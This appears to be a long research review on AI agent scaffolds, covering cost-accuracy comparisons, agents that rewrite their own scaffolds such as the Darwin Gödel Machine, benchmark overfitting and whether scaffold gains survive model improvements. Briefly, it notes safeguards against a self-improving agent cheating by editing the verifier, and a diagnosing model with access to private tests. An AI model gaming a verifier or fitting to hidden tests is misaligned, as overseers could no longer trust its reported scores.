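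On most of the benchmarks, each model ran in both a generalist scaffold, where it takes every action by writing Python, and a specialist scaffold associated with that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of that progress. However, the comparison uses curves that trace the best results under each scaffold, so the two results may come from different models.

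Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy on average, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. But on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the specialist scaffold helped some models and harmed others. A model that beat another in one of the two GAIA scaffolds had only about a 58% chance of also beating it in the other, compared with 50% by pure chance.

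How well a scaffold works depends heavily on the task. Claude Code, for example, did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it had the lowest score of the ten agents running Opus 4.6.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in performance. They first converted each accuracy *p* to a logit:

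logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The conversion gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where they are harder to achieve. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while a rise from 94% to 95% adds 0.19.

Their starting regression predicts the logit from the cost of the run and the benchmark:

logit(accuracy) = a + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect

This accounts for about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519, which penalises extra terms). They then refitted it with a separate effect for each model, and again with a separate effect for each scaffold instead. The scaffold effects improved the fit more than the model effects did. Adding both, in either order, gave similar results.

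The finding concerns performance for a given price. The regression controls for cost, and stronger models usually cost more per token, so the cost term absorbs some of the models' contribution. A comparison of accuracy alone could come out differently.

The scaffolds also have a statistical advantage. Most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one's effect to that benchmark. A model appears on many benchmarks but gets a single effect for all of them, even if it is good at programming and poor at browsing. The sample is also limited to 18 frontier models, and adding the weakest models would increase the share of variation that the choice of model explains.

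Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They use one generalist scaffold as the baseline for every comparison, and a worse one would have made the specialist scaffolds look better. The data don't cover enough time to show whether scaffolds are improving or how much further they could improve. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance, and they describe the work as a first pass. The study is good evidence that a poor choice of scaffold can be very expensive, but weaker evidence that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

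In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more computation a model's initial training would need to match the gain from a technique applied afterwards, such as a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues report that some techniques matched the gain from using 10 to 100 times as much computation. For LATS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action as branches of a tree, the figure was about 10 times. The models and scaffolds of that period were much simpler, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

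### Models that rewrite scaffolds

People used to improve scaffolds by reading failed attempts, guessing at the cause, and changing the code. A coding agent can now do the same. It receives the scaffold's code and records of past runs, proposes a change, and tests the new version on a set of tasks. The process repeats, and the scores determine which versions to build on. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

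The Darwin Gödel Machine made this approach well known in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark. They began with a simple agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, a shell and an editor. In each round, OpenAI's o1 read the log of a failed task and described one general improvement, which the agent then added to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined an archive of possible parents for later versions, even if it scored lower than its parent.

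To choose a parent, the system gives each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working descendants it has produced directly. An agent that solved 50% of tasks and has four such descendants gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 30% and has none gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker but unexplored agent.

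Building on weaker agents improved the results. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. When the system always built on the highest scorer, it reached 39.7%, and when it kept only the latest version, it reached 23.0%. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because each new version had to attempt dozens of tasks.

Part of the gain came from repairing an unusually weak starting point. The first editor could only show or overwrite entire files, and one of the system's changes was to let it view and edit smaller parts of them, which SWE-agent already did in 2024. The improved scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, and with o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. A second run, on a set of programming exercises in several languages called Polyglot,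 produced a scaffold that raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. That scaffold added only about one point to each Claude model's score, perhaps because both already scored above 30% without it.

Several other systems use the same basic loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 went from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* puts the cost of a run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

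*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has the agent decide what to edit by making controlled comparisons between attempts, whereas earlier systems usually looked at one agent's failure on one task. Using an open model from the Qwen family, it reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. The resulting scaffold scored 96.9% on Polyglot with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it is hard to tell how much the scaffold contributed without DeepSeek's score in a plain one. The final scores of these systems also come from models of very different strength, so they don't show which search method is best.

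By 2026, the searches had become faster and were starting from better agents. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three roles, with one agent attempting the tasks, another analysing the records, and a third editing the scaffold. Each edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix and which it might break. The next round tested the prediction, and the system reverted edits that didn't work. The editing agent couldn't alter the verifier, switch models or increase reasoning, which ruled out some obvious ways to cheat. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The editing agent reliably predicted which tasks an edit would fix but largely failed to predict which it would break.

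Lee and colleagues started their search from two strong public scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the better of these scored 74.7% and the scaffold they found scored 76.4%, a gain of one or two tasks. With Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%.

All of these searches need a capable model to propose the changes. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared five recent models in this role on four kinds of task. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved:

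gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On a Terminal-Bench task set where the starting scaffold scored 24.1%, Claude Opus 5 achieved the largest gain, 0.29, which corresponds to a final score of about 46%. GPT-5.6 Terra gained only 0.01 and 0.04 on the same tasks in two different scaffolds.

Progress in scaffolds depends partly on progress in training. Ursekar and colleagues found that replacing the rewriting model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, while replacing the scaffold it worked in changed it by 0.079. On a document question-answering task, the gain rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved in early 2026.

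| Search | Starting score | Final score | Reported effort | Did the search use the tasks in the final test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified subset | 20.0% | 50.0% | 2 weeks, about $22,000 | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.7% | 77.0% | About 32 hours | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | A few hours | Yes |
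| Ursekar and colleagues, Terminal-Bench, best result | 24.1% | About 46% | At most four passes through each set of search tasks | No |

### Fitting a scaffold to its benchmark

The last column of the table raises the objection that if a search tries dozens of scaffolds on the same tasks and reports the best one, that scaffold may work well only on those tasks. Chance alone would also produce some apparent improvement. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 70%, and random variation moves each measured score by about three points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten will score between 74% and 75% on average.

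Researchers know about the problem. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks because they considered the benchmark too small to divide, and they describe this as standard practice for Terminal-Bench. They checked the resulting code by hand and with automated searches for strings from particular tasks. They argue that overfitting is easier to detect in code than in weights because anyone reading the code can see a rule written for one task. That is true of crude cases, but a reader would have more trouble spotting a time limit or general advice that happens to suit the benchmark.

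In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures had access to the benchmark's private tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no solutions written for specific tests.

Hidden test tasks provide a better check. Ursekar and colleagues divided each benchmark into three parts. The model rewriting the scaffold had access to full records from the first part but only total scores from the second. It had no access to the third, which a separate server used to test the final scaffold. The best gains on the third part were still large, so scaffold improvements can carry over to new tasks of the same kind. In most runs, though, the final score was lower than the run's best score on the second part. Ursekar and colleagues note that overfitting or a difference in difficulty between the two parts could explain this.

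Moving a scaffold to another benchmark is a harder test, and the results vary. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as searching on Polyglot itself did. The scaffold it found on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The classification scaffold that Lee and colleagues found averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

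Lin and colleagues ran their Terminal-Bench scaffold on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 75.6%, two tasks more than the bare scaffold's 75.2%, and used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they report gains of 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other families, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek. They take these gains as a sign that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. The gains do show that the scaffold wasn't fitted to GPT-5.4 alone, but notes that suit the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would help any model that attempts them. The small gain on SWE-bench suggests that a good part of the improvement was specific to Terminal-Bench.

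Fitting a scaffold closely to a benchmark is no disadvantage to a company that wants an agent for one recurring job, if the benchmark resembles that job. The close fit matters when someone treats the score as a measure of general ability. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the specialist scaffolds in their data may be overfitted, but they note that many are quite general in design even though each is associated with one benchmark.

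### EnIGMA and the weaker models

The argument over which models benefit from a scaffold came up early in security. EnIGMA, a 2024 scaffold for capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, presented command results in a structured form that a model could interpret easily, and it could have a language model summarise very long outputs. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits EnIGMA with substantial progress on complex security tasks. The paper also says that such scaffolds fell short with open models, a claim the same researchers later repeated for CTF-Dojo, and that most of these models couldn't plan over many steps or use tools strategically.

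Their own tests are consistent with this, since the Qwen3 models scored low before further training when run in EnIGMA+, a faster version of the scaffold. But low scores in one scaffold don't show that the scaffold failed to help. Testing that would require running the same open model with and without EnIGMA's tools and comparing its gain with a proprietary model's.

The difference also seems to depend on the strength of the model, not on whether its weights are public. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues report comparable results in EnIGMA+ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3-0324.

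Later results from general terminal work suggest that better scaffolds can help weaker models too. Lin and colleagues' scaffold gave the largest gains to the models with the lowest starting scores. Haiku 4.5 solved more than twice as many tasks with its best scaffold as with its worst. All these models are much newer than those in the EnIGMA comparison, and even the smaller ones have probably had extensive training in tool use. A model may need some minimum skill with tools before a better scaffold helps much.

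## Whether scaffold gains last as models improve

Developers who have built an elaborate scaffold for one model must decide whether to keep it when the next model arrives. Its value may fade because newer models plan, test their work and recover from errors unprompted, which closes the performance gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds. Alternatively, the gap may stay the same or grow because stronger models get more out of scaffolds. A weak model can write a to-do list and then ignore it, or give a second model muddled instructions, whereas a strong one can follow the list and delegate clearly.

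A model could be trained directly to absorb a scaffold's gains. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) treats a model with its scaffold as a teacher and trains a student of the same size to reproduce the teacher's behavior. The tests include Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game, with a scaffold that makes the model backtrack. The paper considers two possible obstacles. The student may be too small to carry out the scaffold's procedure, or it may need more reasoning steps. A student that only needs more steps could do without the scaffold but would still use the extra computation.

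To tell absorption from better use, researchers can measure how the gap changes from an old model to a new one at equal budgets:

```
change in gap = (new model, elaborate − new model, simple)
              − (old model, elaborate − old model, simple)
```

Suppose the old model solves 20% of tasks in the simple scaffold and 40% in the elaborate one, while the new model solves 70% and 75%. The elaborate scaffold's advantage has shrunk from 20 points to 5. Some shrinkage is inevitable near the top of the scale, since a model that already solves 95% can gain at most 5 points. Converting the scores to logits helps to check for this ceiling effect. Here the advantage also shrinks in logits, from 0.98 to 0.25, so the ceiling doesn't explain it.

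A gain can also last in different senses. A particular scaffold may keep helping new models. It may stop helping, while a different scaffold better suited to the new model helps as much as the old one did. Or scores may converge across scaffolds while one still costs much less to run.

### Whether the same scaffold keeps helping

On bug repair, the advantage of a given scaffold seems to fade, though it was once large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort at elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) and 62.2% with a lot. That gap is no longer current, since both the model and its scaffolds are long out of date.

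In 2025, the SWE-bench and SWE-agent team built mini-SWE-agent to test how simple a coding agent could be. Its core is about 100 lines of Python that pass the model's commands to a shell and return the output. It lacks the special editing commands that had helped GPT-4 Turbo a year earlier. With Claude Sonnet 4, it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 70% that Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished scaffold. Later models scored higher in the same loop. The project's documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, reports 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

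These scores show that strong models don't need an elaborate scaffold to do well, but not how much one would raise their scores. Many leaderboards can't show that either, because they use the same scaffold for every model. SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in mini-SWE-agent when they want to compare models instead of whole agents, and Epoch AI describes the same practice for DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks.

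*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares leaderboard entries that used the same model in different scaffolds. OpenHands, a more elaborate open-source scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.47 points with a stronger model. Leaderboard entries don't necessarily share a budget, so this comparison is only suggestive.

They also ran a more controlled experiment with ten open-weight models, five each from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from weak to strong. Each model attempted the same 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, once in mini-SWE-agent and once in OpenCode, a full coding product. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models, and its advantage shrank as the models improved. This is the best evidence for absorption because it covers several models from each family under matched conditions. However, each task was limited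 by steps (250) rather than tokens, and every model ran with extended reasoning switched off.

Evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. The agent then takes the highest-rated action.

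Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage over these scaffolds, even though their developers had optimised them for their own models. METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Both scaffolds in each comparison had the same budget, 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

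This result is only weak evidence for absorption. Months of commercial engineering added nothing measurable, but METR had also seen no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so there is no sign of an earlier gap that later closed. In the GPT-5 comparison, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, was the more elaborate one, since Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct. Triframe came out ahead in about 85% of the samples, which isn't statistically significant but doesn't suggest that GPT-5 had stopped benefiting from elaborate scaffolds.

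The commercial scaffolds were also at a disadvantage because their developers had designed them for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Scaffolds built for interactive work may not suit tests in which the agent works alone.

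Scaffolds also change, often several times a week, while a model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold from Alibaba, with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The share of tasks resolved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

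*Don't Blame the LLM*, a summary of the study for Codex users, reports scores from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%. The rank correlation between a release's position in the sequence and its score was 0.208 (p = 0.231). Chance could account for much of the range in scores. If each of a release's 100 attempts had an independent 30.5% chance of success, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 19 points. The actual chance variation is smaller because every release attempted the same tasks, but the experiment could still easily miss a gradual gain of a few points.

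Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped each attempt after 600 seconds, so later releases, which made many more tool calls, may have run out of time on some attempts. Many of the changes may also have served purposes that SWE-bench doesn't measure, such as security and support for extensions. Because the model never changed, the study can't show whether better models absorb scaffold gains. It does show that developers can't count on a newer scaffold release to improve an existing model's results, even when they built the scaffold for that model family.

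Releases that changed context management or the layer that communicates with the model were the most likely to coincide with worse results. The regressions that the researchers traced had passed all of the project's automated checks, because those checks test whether the scaffold's code works, not how well the agent performs. Users often blame the model for such declines.

### Whether some scaffold still helps

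A scaffold can become unnecessary for one kind of work but remain useful for another. Hu and colleagues ran the same two scaffolds and ten models on ProgramBench, where the agent has to produce an entire codebase, and on GitTaskBench, where it uses existing repositories to complete practical tasks. The pattern from bug repair reversed, with the elaborate scaffold helping the stronger models while weaker ones couldn't use it reliably.

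They then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on the full 200 tasks of ProgramBench. Structured file tools and subagents with task-specific roles gave the most consistent gains. A subagent is a separate session that handles part of the work. Compressing the context or using subagents with general software-engineering roles could lower the score. All the components together raised the scores of two strong models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 7.37 and 6.21 points. Scaffolds could thus still improve the scores of strong models, but developers had to choose the components carefully.

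Bug repair may differ from building a codebase because, as Hu and colleagues point out, repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and often need only local edits. Training data for this routine is also plentiful, as the environments built from old bug fixes show. On newer and more open-ended work, an agent has more ways to lose track, and a model needs some skill before it can benefit from the extra structure a scaffold provides. If so, models absorb the gains from scaffolds one type of task at a time, and scaffolds keep helping on tasks at the limit of what models can do. This explanation remains tentative because the comparison covers only two scaffolds, with samples of 70 tasks from ProgramBench and 54 from GitTaskBench.

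Starace tested the absorption hypothesis on GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants. He registered his predictions before collecting the data, including one that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Five models attempted questions from the benchmark's two easier levels, with three attempts per question, in each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the plain loop
- a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles
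- a scaffold that has the model write a full plan and then carry it out in a fresh session

The clearest comparison is within Anthropic's Claude family. At Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve, where the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given set-up and its score in the best known one.

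That cautious conclusion still holds, but the 28-point figure is weak evidence for it. The figure leaves out attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's API, which mainly hit the two structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points, which is probably too low. More importantly, ReAct had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared tools and had almost the same estimated effect on Opus, so much of the gap could be due to tools rather than planning.

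Starace also ran all the models with reasoning mode off to limit costs. A model that can reason at length before acting may do much of its own planning, so this choice removed one of the main ways a strong model could make a planning scaffold redundant. The Level 1 results are ambiguous too. Haiku's gap was large because it answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly with the scaffold that plans first. The gap narrowed in stronger models partly because an elaborate scaffold stopped harming them, which is different from a helpful scaffold becoming unnecessary.

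Results from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are cleaner evidence that a scaffold's structure can still matter, because they compare two scaffolds with the same tools. At Level 2, the model scored 86.0% with the scaffold that plans first and 75.2% with the one that uses a planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across all three scaffolds. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold that works well with one strong model will suit another.

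The largest recent gap between scaffolds is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goals by playing. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

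OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the two sets of results come close to the four measurements needed, although the tasks differ.

| Model and reasoning setting | Task set | Official or Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
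| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum setting, the gap is 25 points for the older model and about 36 for the newer one. The newer model's gap would probably be wider if its score had not come so close to 100%. The older model's score roughly tripled, which the newer model's score couldn't do because it started at 62.7%. The tasks differ, so the gaps can't be compared precisely, but there is no sign that the gap closed.

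The two scaffolds differ in what earlier information they keep available to the model, and neither tells it how to plan or check its work. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record grew long enough, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. A more skilled model still couldn't recover the discarded information. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gap reflects a mismatch between the scaffold and the training.

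However, a stronger model can take better notes, which lets it absorb some of the scaffold's gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand, more precisely than other models did. Astra had apparently learned to make up for some of the missing memory, but restoring that memory still raised its score by more than a third.

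Weaker models can still gain a lot from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.8% to 76.3%. All 57 runs beat the score without a scaffold, and the best scaffold lifted the model above the larger GPT-5.4 running without one. However, the benchmarks tested reasoning rather than tasks in executable environments, and the baseline was a single direct call, which is a much lower baseline than a command loop. The result is good evidence that scaffolds can still help small models, but not that elaborate scaffolds beat simple ones on terminal work.

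### Whether the saving in cost remains

Two scaffolds can solve the same number of tasks at very different prices, as the most extreme Holistic Agent Leaderboard results showed. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, looked for such differences by running two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Each attempt was limited to 15 minutes. Tokens per solved task is the total number of tokens used, including those from failed attempts, divided by the number of successes.

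| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differed by no more than 8 points for either model, while OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so the differences in success could easily be due to chance. Differences may be larger on some types of task. On tasks that required a fresh implementation, OpenHands-SDK solved 69% and the others 38%, though each figure is based on only 16 attempts.

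Vats and Golev suggest that the cost gap comes mainly from the amount of text in each turn, since OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose. OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which it neither edited a file nor ran a new command, and each of these turns sends the whole conversation to the model again.

The 40-fold figure is uncertain because the scaffolds reported their own token counts in different ways. Goose's figures with Qwen are about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or roughly 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. Goose's count seems too low to include the instructions and growing history that a scaffold must send each turn. Vats and Golev argue that their ratio is sound because Goose does report a total, but they also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. If Goose's total leaves out repeated context,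 much of the apparent saving isn't real.

The comparison between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode is safer because both report tokens in the same format. At the same success rates, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, but even this difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. Starace's results for Gemini at Level 2 show a difference of similar size. A correct answer cost $0.23 in the scaffold that planned first and $0.41 in the one with three roles, which was also less accurate.

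The saving remained substantial with the stronger of the two OpenAI models, but the measures for the two are too different to show whether the proportional saving grew or shrank. With context management enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. For Astra, ARC Prize compared the runs in which both scaffolds solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, and found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and was about 3.7 times faster. At the maximum setting, the cost of the full test fell from $26,098 to $17,332.

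A scaffold's token savings should outlast many gains in accuracy, because they don't depend on a weakness in the model. Any model, however capable, has to process the tokens that a scaffold sends it. But later releases of a scaffold can lose these savings, as Qwen Code's rising token use shows. If a model takes over a scaffold's planning and checking, it may use reasoning tokens to do that work, so a fair comparison has to count those tokens as well as the scaffold's calls.

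## Whether trained gains carry over to other scaffolds and tasks

A gain from training is stored in the model's weights, so it lasts as long as the model is in use, but it may depend on the scaffold or the kind of task used in training. Developers who switch to a better base model have to repeat the training or do without the gain.

### SWE-agent-LM on security tasks

In Cyber-Zero, gains from training on software repair failed to carry over to security tasks. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of open-weight models that had learned software repair from recorded SWE-agent sessions, on 323 capture-the-flag challenges in EnIGMA+. The 32B version, which resolves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, solved 12.7% of the challenges, and the 7B version solved none. The researchers then trained these models and two general ones on 9,464 simulated security trajectories and tested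 them all again.

| Model | Before security training | After security training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-Instruct as the base model, but they state that SWE-agent-LM descends from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a programming version. The table has no row for that parent, which may already have been weak in this scaffold, so the gap between the rows doesn't measure how much the repair training hurt performance. The label could also be a mistake, since the paper cites the Coder version's technical report for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Still, a general 7B model solved 31 of the 91 high-school challenges, so SWE-agent-LM's score of zero suggests that something went badly wrong in the repair training.

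One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which narrow training damages unrelated abilities. This can happen because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. The other possible cause is that the model carries over habits from training. A model trained only on bug repair may keep issuing commands in the format it learned, or keep editing code and rerunning tests, in a scaffold that expects something else. It could then fail a challenge even though it has the knowledge to solve it.

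For the 7B model, the evidence favours habit over lost knowledge as the explanation. When Zhuo and colleagues read its attempts, they found basic failures to follow instructions. After security training, it solved 54 challenges, the same number as the general 7B model with the same training. If it had lost a lot of knowledge, it would probably have solved fewer. The test isn't decisive, though, because the security trajectories taught both the format and the subject, so they could have corrected the habit or restored the knowledge.

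The 32B model's result is harder to explain. The model could follow basic instructions, but it solved 41 challenges while the general model solved 75. High-school-level challenges accounted for 31 of the 34 challenges in that gap. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills don't transfer to security. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the two 32B models solved similar numbers of challenges (85 and 90) after the same further training.

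A capable model can fail on format alone. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes an in-house test of whether models write correctly formatted tool calls for five coding scaffolds. GLM-4.7 scored 100% for one scaffold and 0% for another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. Yet GLM-4.7 resolved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified in each of three scaffolds.

Specialised training also does not have to damage general knowledge. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 87.7% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and Qwen3-Next, a general model from the same base, scores 87.9%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the coding model scores 83.1% and the general model 69.6%. These are two finished models, not one model before and after training, and the coding model's training included much besides agent tasks. But the scores show that a developer can specialise a model without the damage that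 specialised training may have done to SWE-agent-LM. The Qwen Team limited the share of synthetic data in the intermediate training stage because too much could over-specialise the model.

A developer can also try to restore what a training stage has damaged. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe this for an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. They trained it on one domain after another and saw scores in some domains fall as others rose. They then had the model write answers while an earlier version of it, chosen for its strength in the relevant domain, assessed every token:

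a_t = log p_earlier(y_t) − log p_current(y_t)

If the earlier version gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.2, the result is log(0.4/0.2), or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. In a test on mathematics alone, this method brought the model back to the earlier version's level within 30 training steps. It requires a strong earlier version for each ability the developer wants to keep, so it protects only the abilities that someone thought to measure.

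### From a fixed workflow to an agent loop

SWE-agent-LM was tested on a new scaffold and a new kind of task at once. Two studies kept the task, bug repair, and changed only the scaffold. Both began with an "agentless" workflow, in which software sets the order of the steps and the model never chooses its next command. The model names the file that needs changing, writes the edit and may also write a test, each in a single response.

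In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B in three stages. The first used about 150 billion tokens. Roughly 70 billion came from real code changes, and the rest were synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents at work, repeated four times. The second stage used reasoning examples from another model, DeepSeek R1. The third was reinforcement learning on code edits, with test results as the reward. The synthetic examples in the first stage gave the model some training in working as an agent.

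In SWE-agent, the finished model resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, but only after further training on 5,016 SWE-agent trajectories. SWE-agent-LM, which was trained on the same trajectories, reached 40.2%. It has fewer than half as many parameters, so the difference can't be attributed to the workflow training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues made a better comparison by training the original Qwen2.5-72B and the version from each later stage on between zero and 5,016 SWE-agent trajectories. The final version needed about 100 trajectories to match the original's performance with all 5,016. But with none, it did worse in SWE-agent than the version from before reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to the workflow's format.

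This is good evidence for the habit explanation. A hundred examples of bug repair are too few to teach a model much about programming, but they are enough for it to learn to apply its existing skill in a new scaffold.

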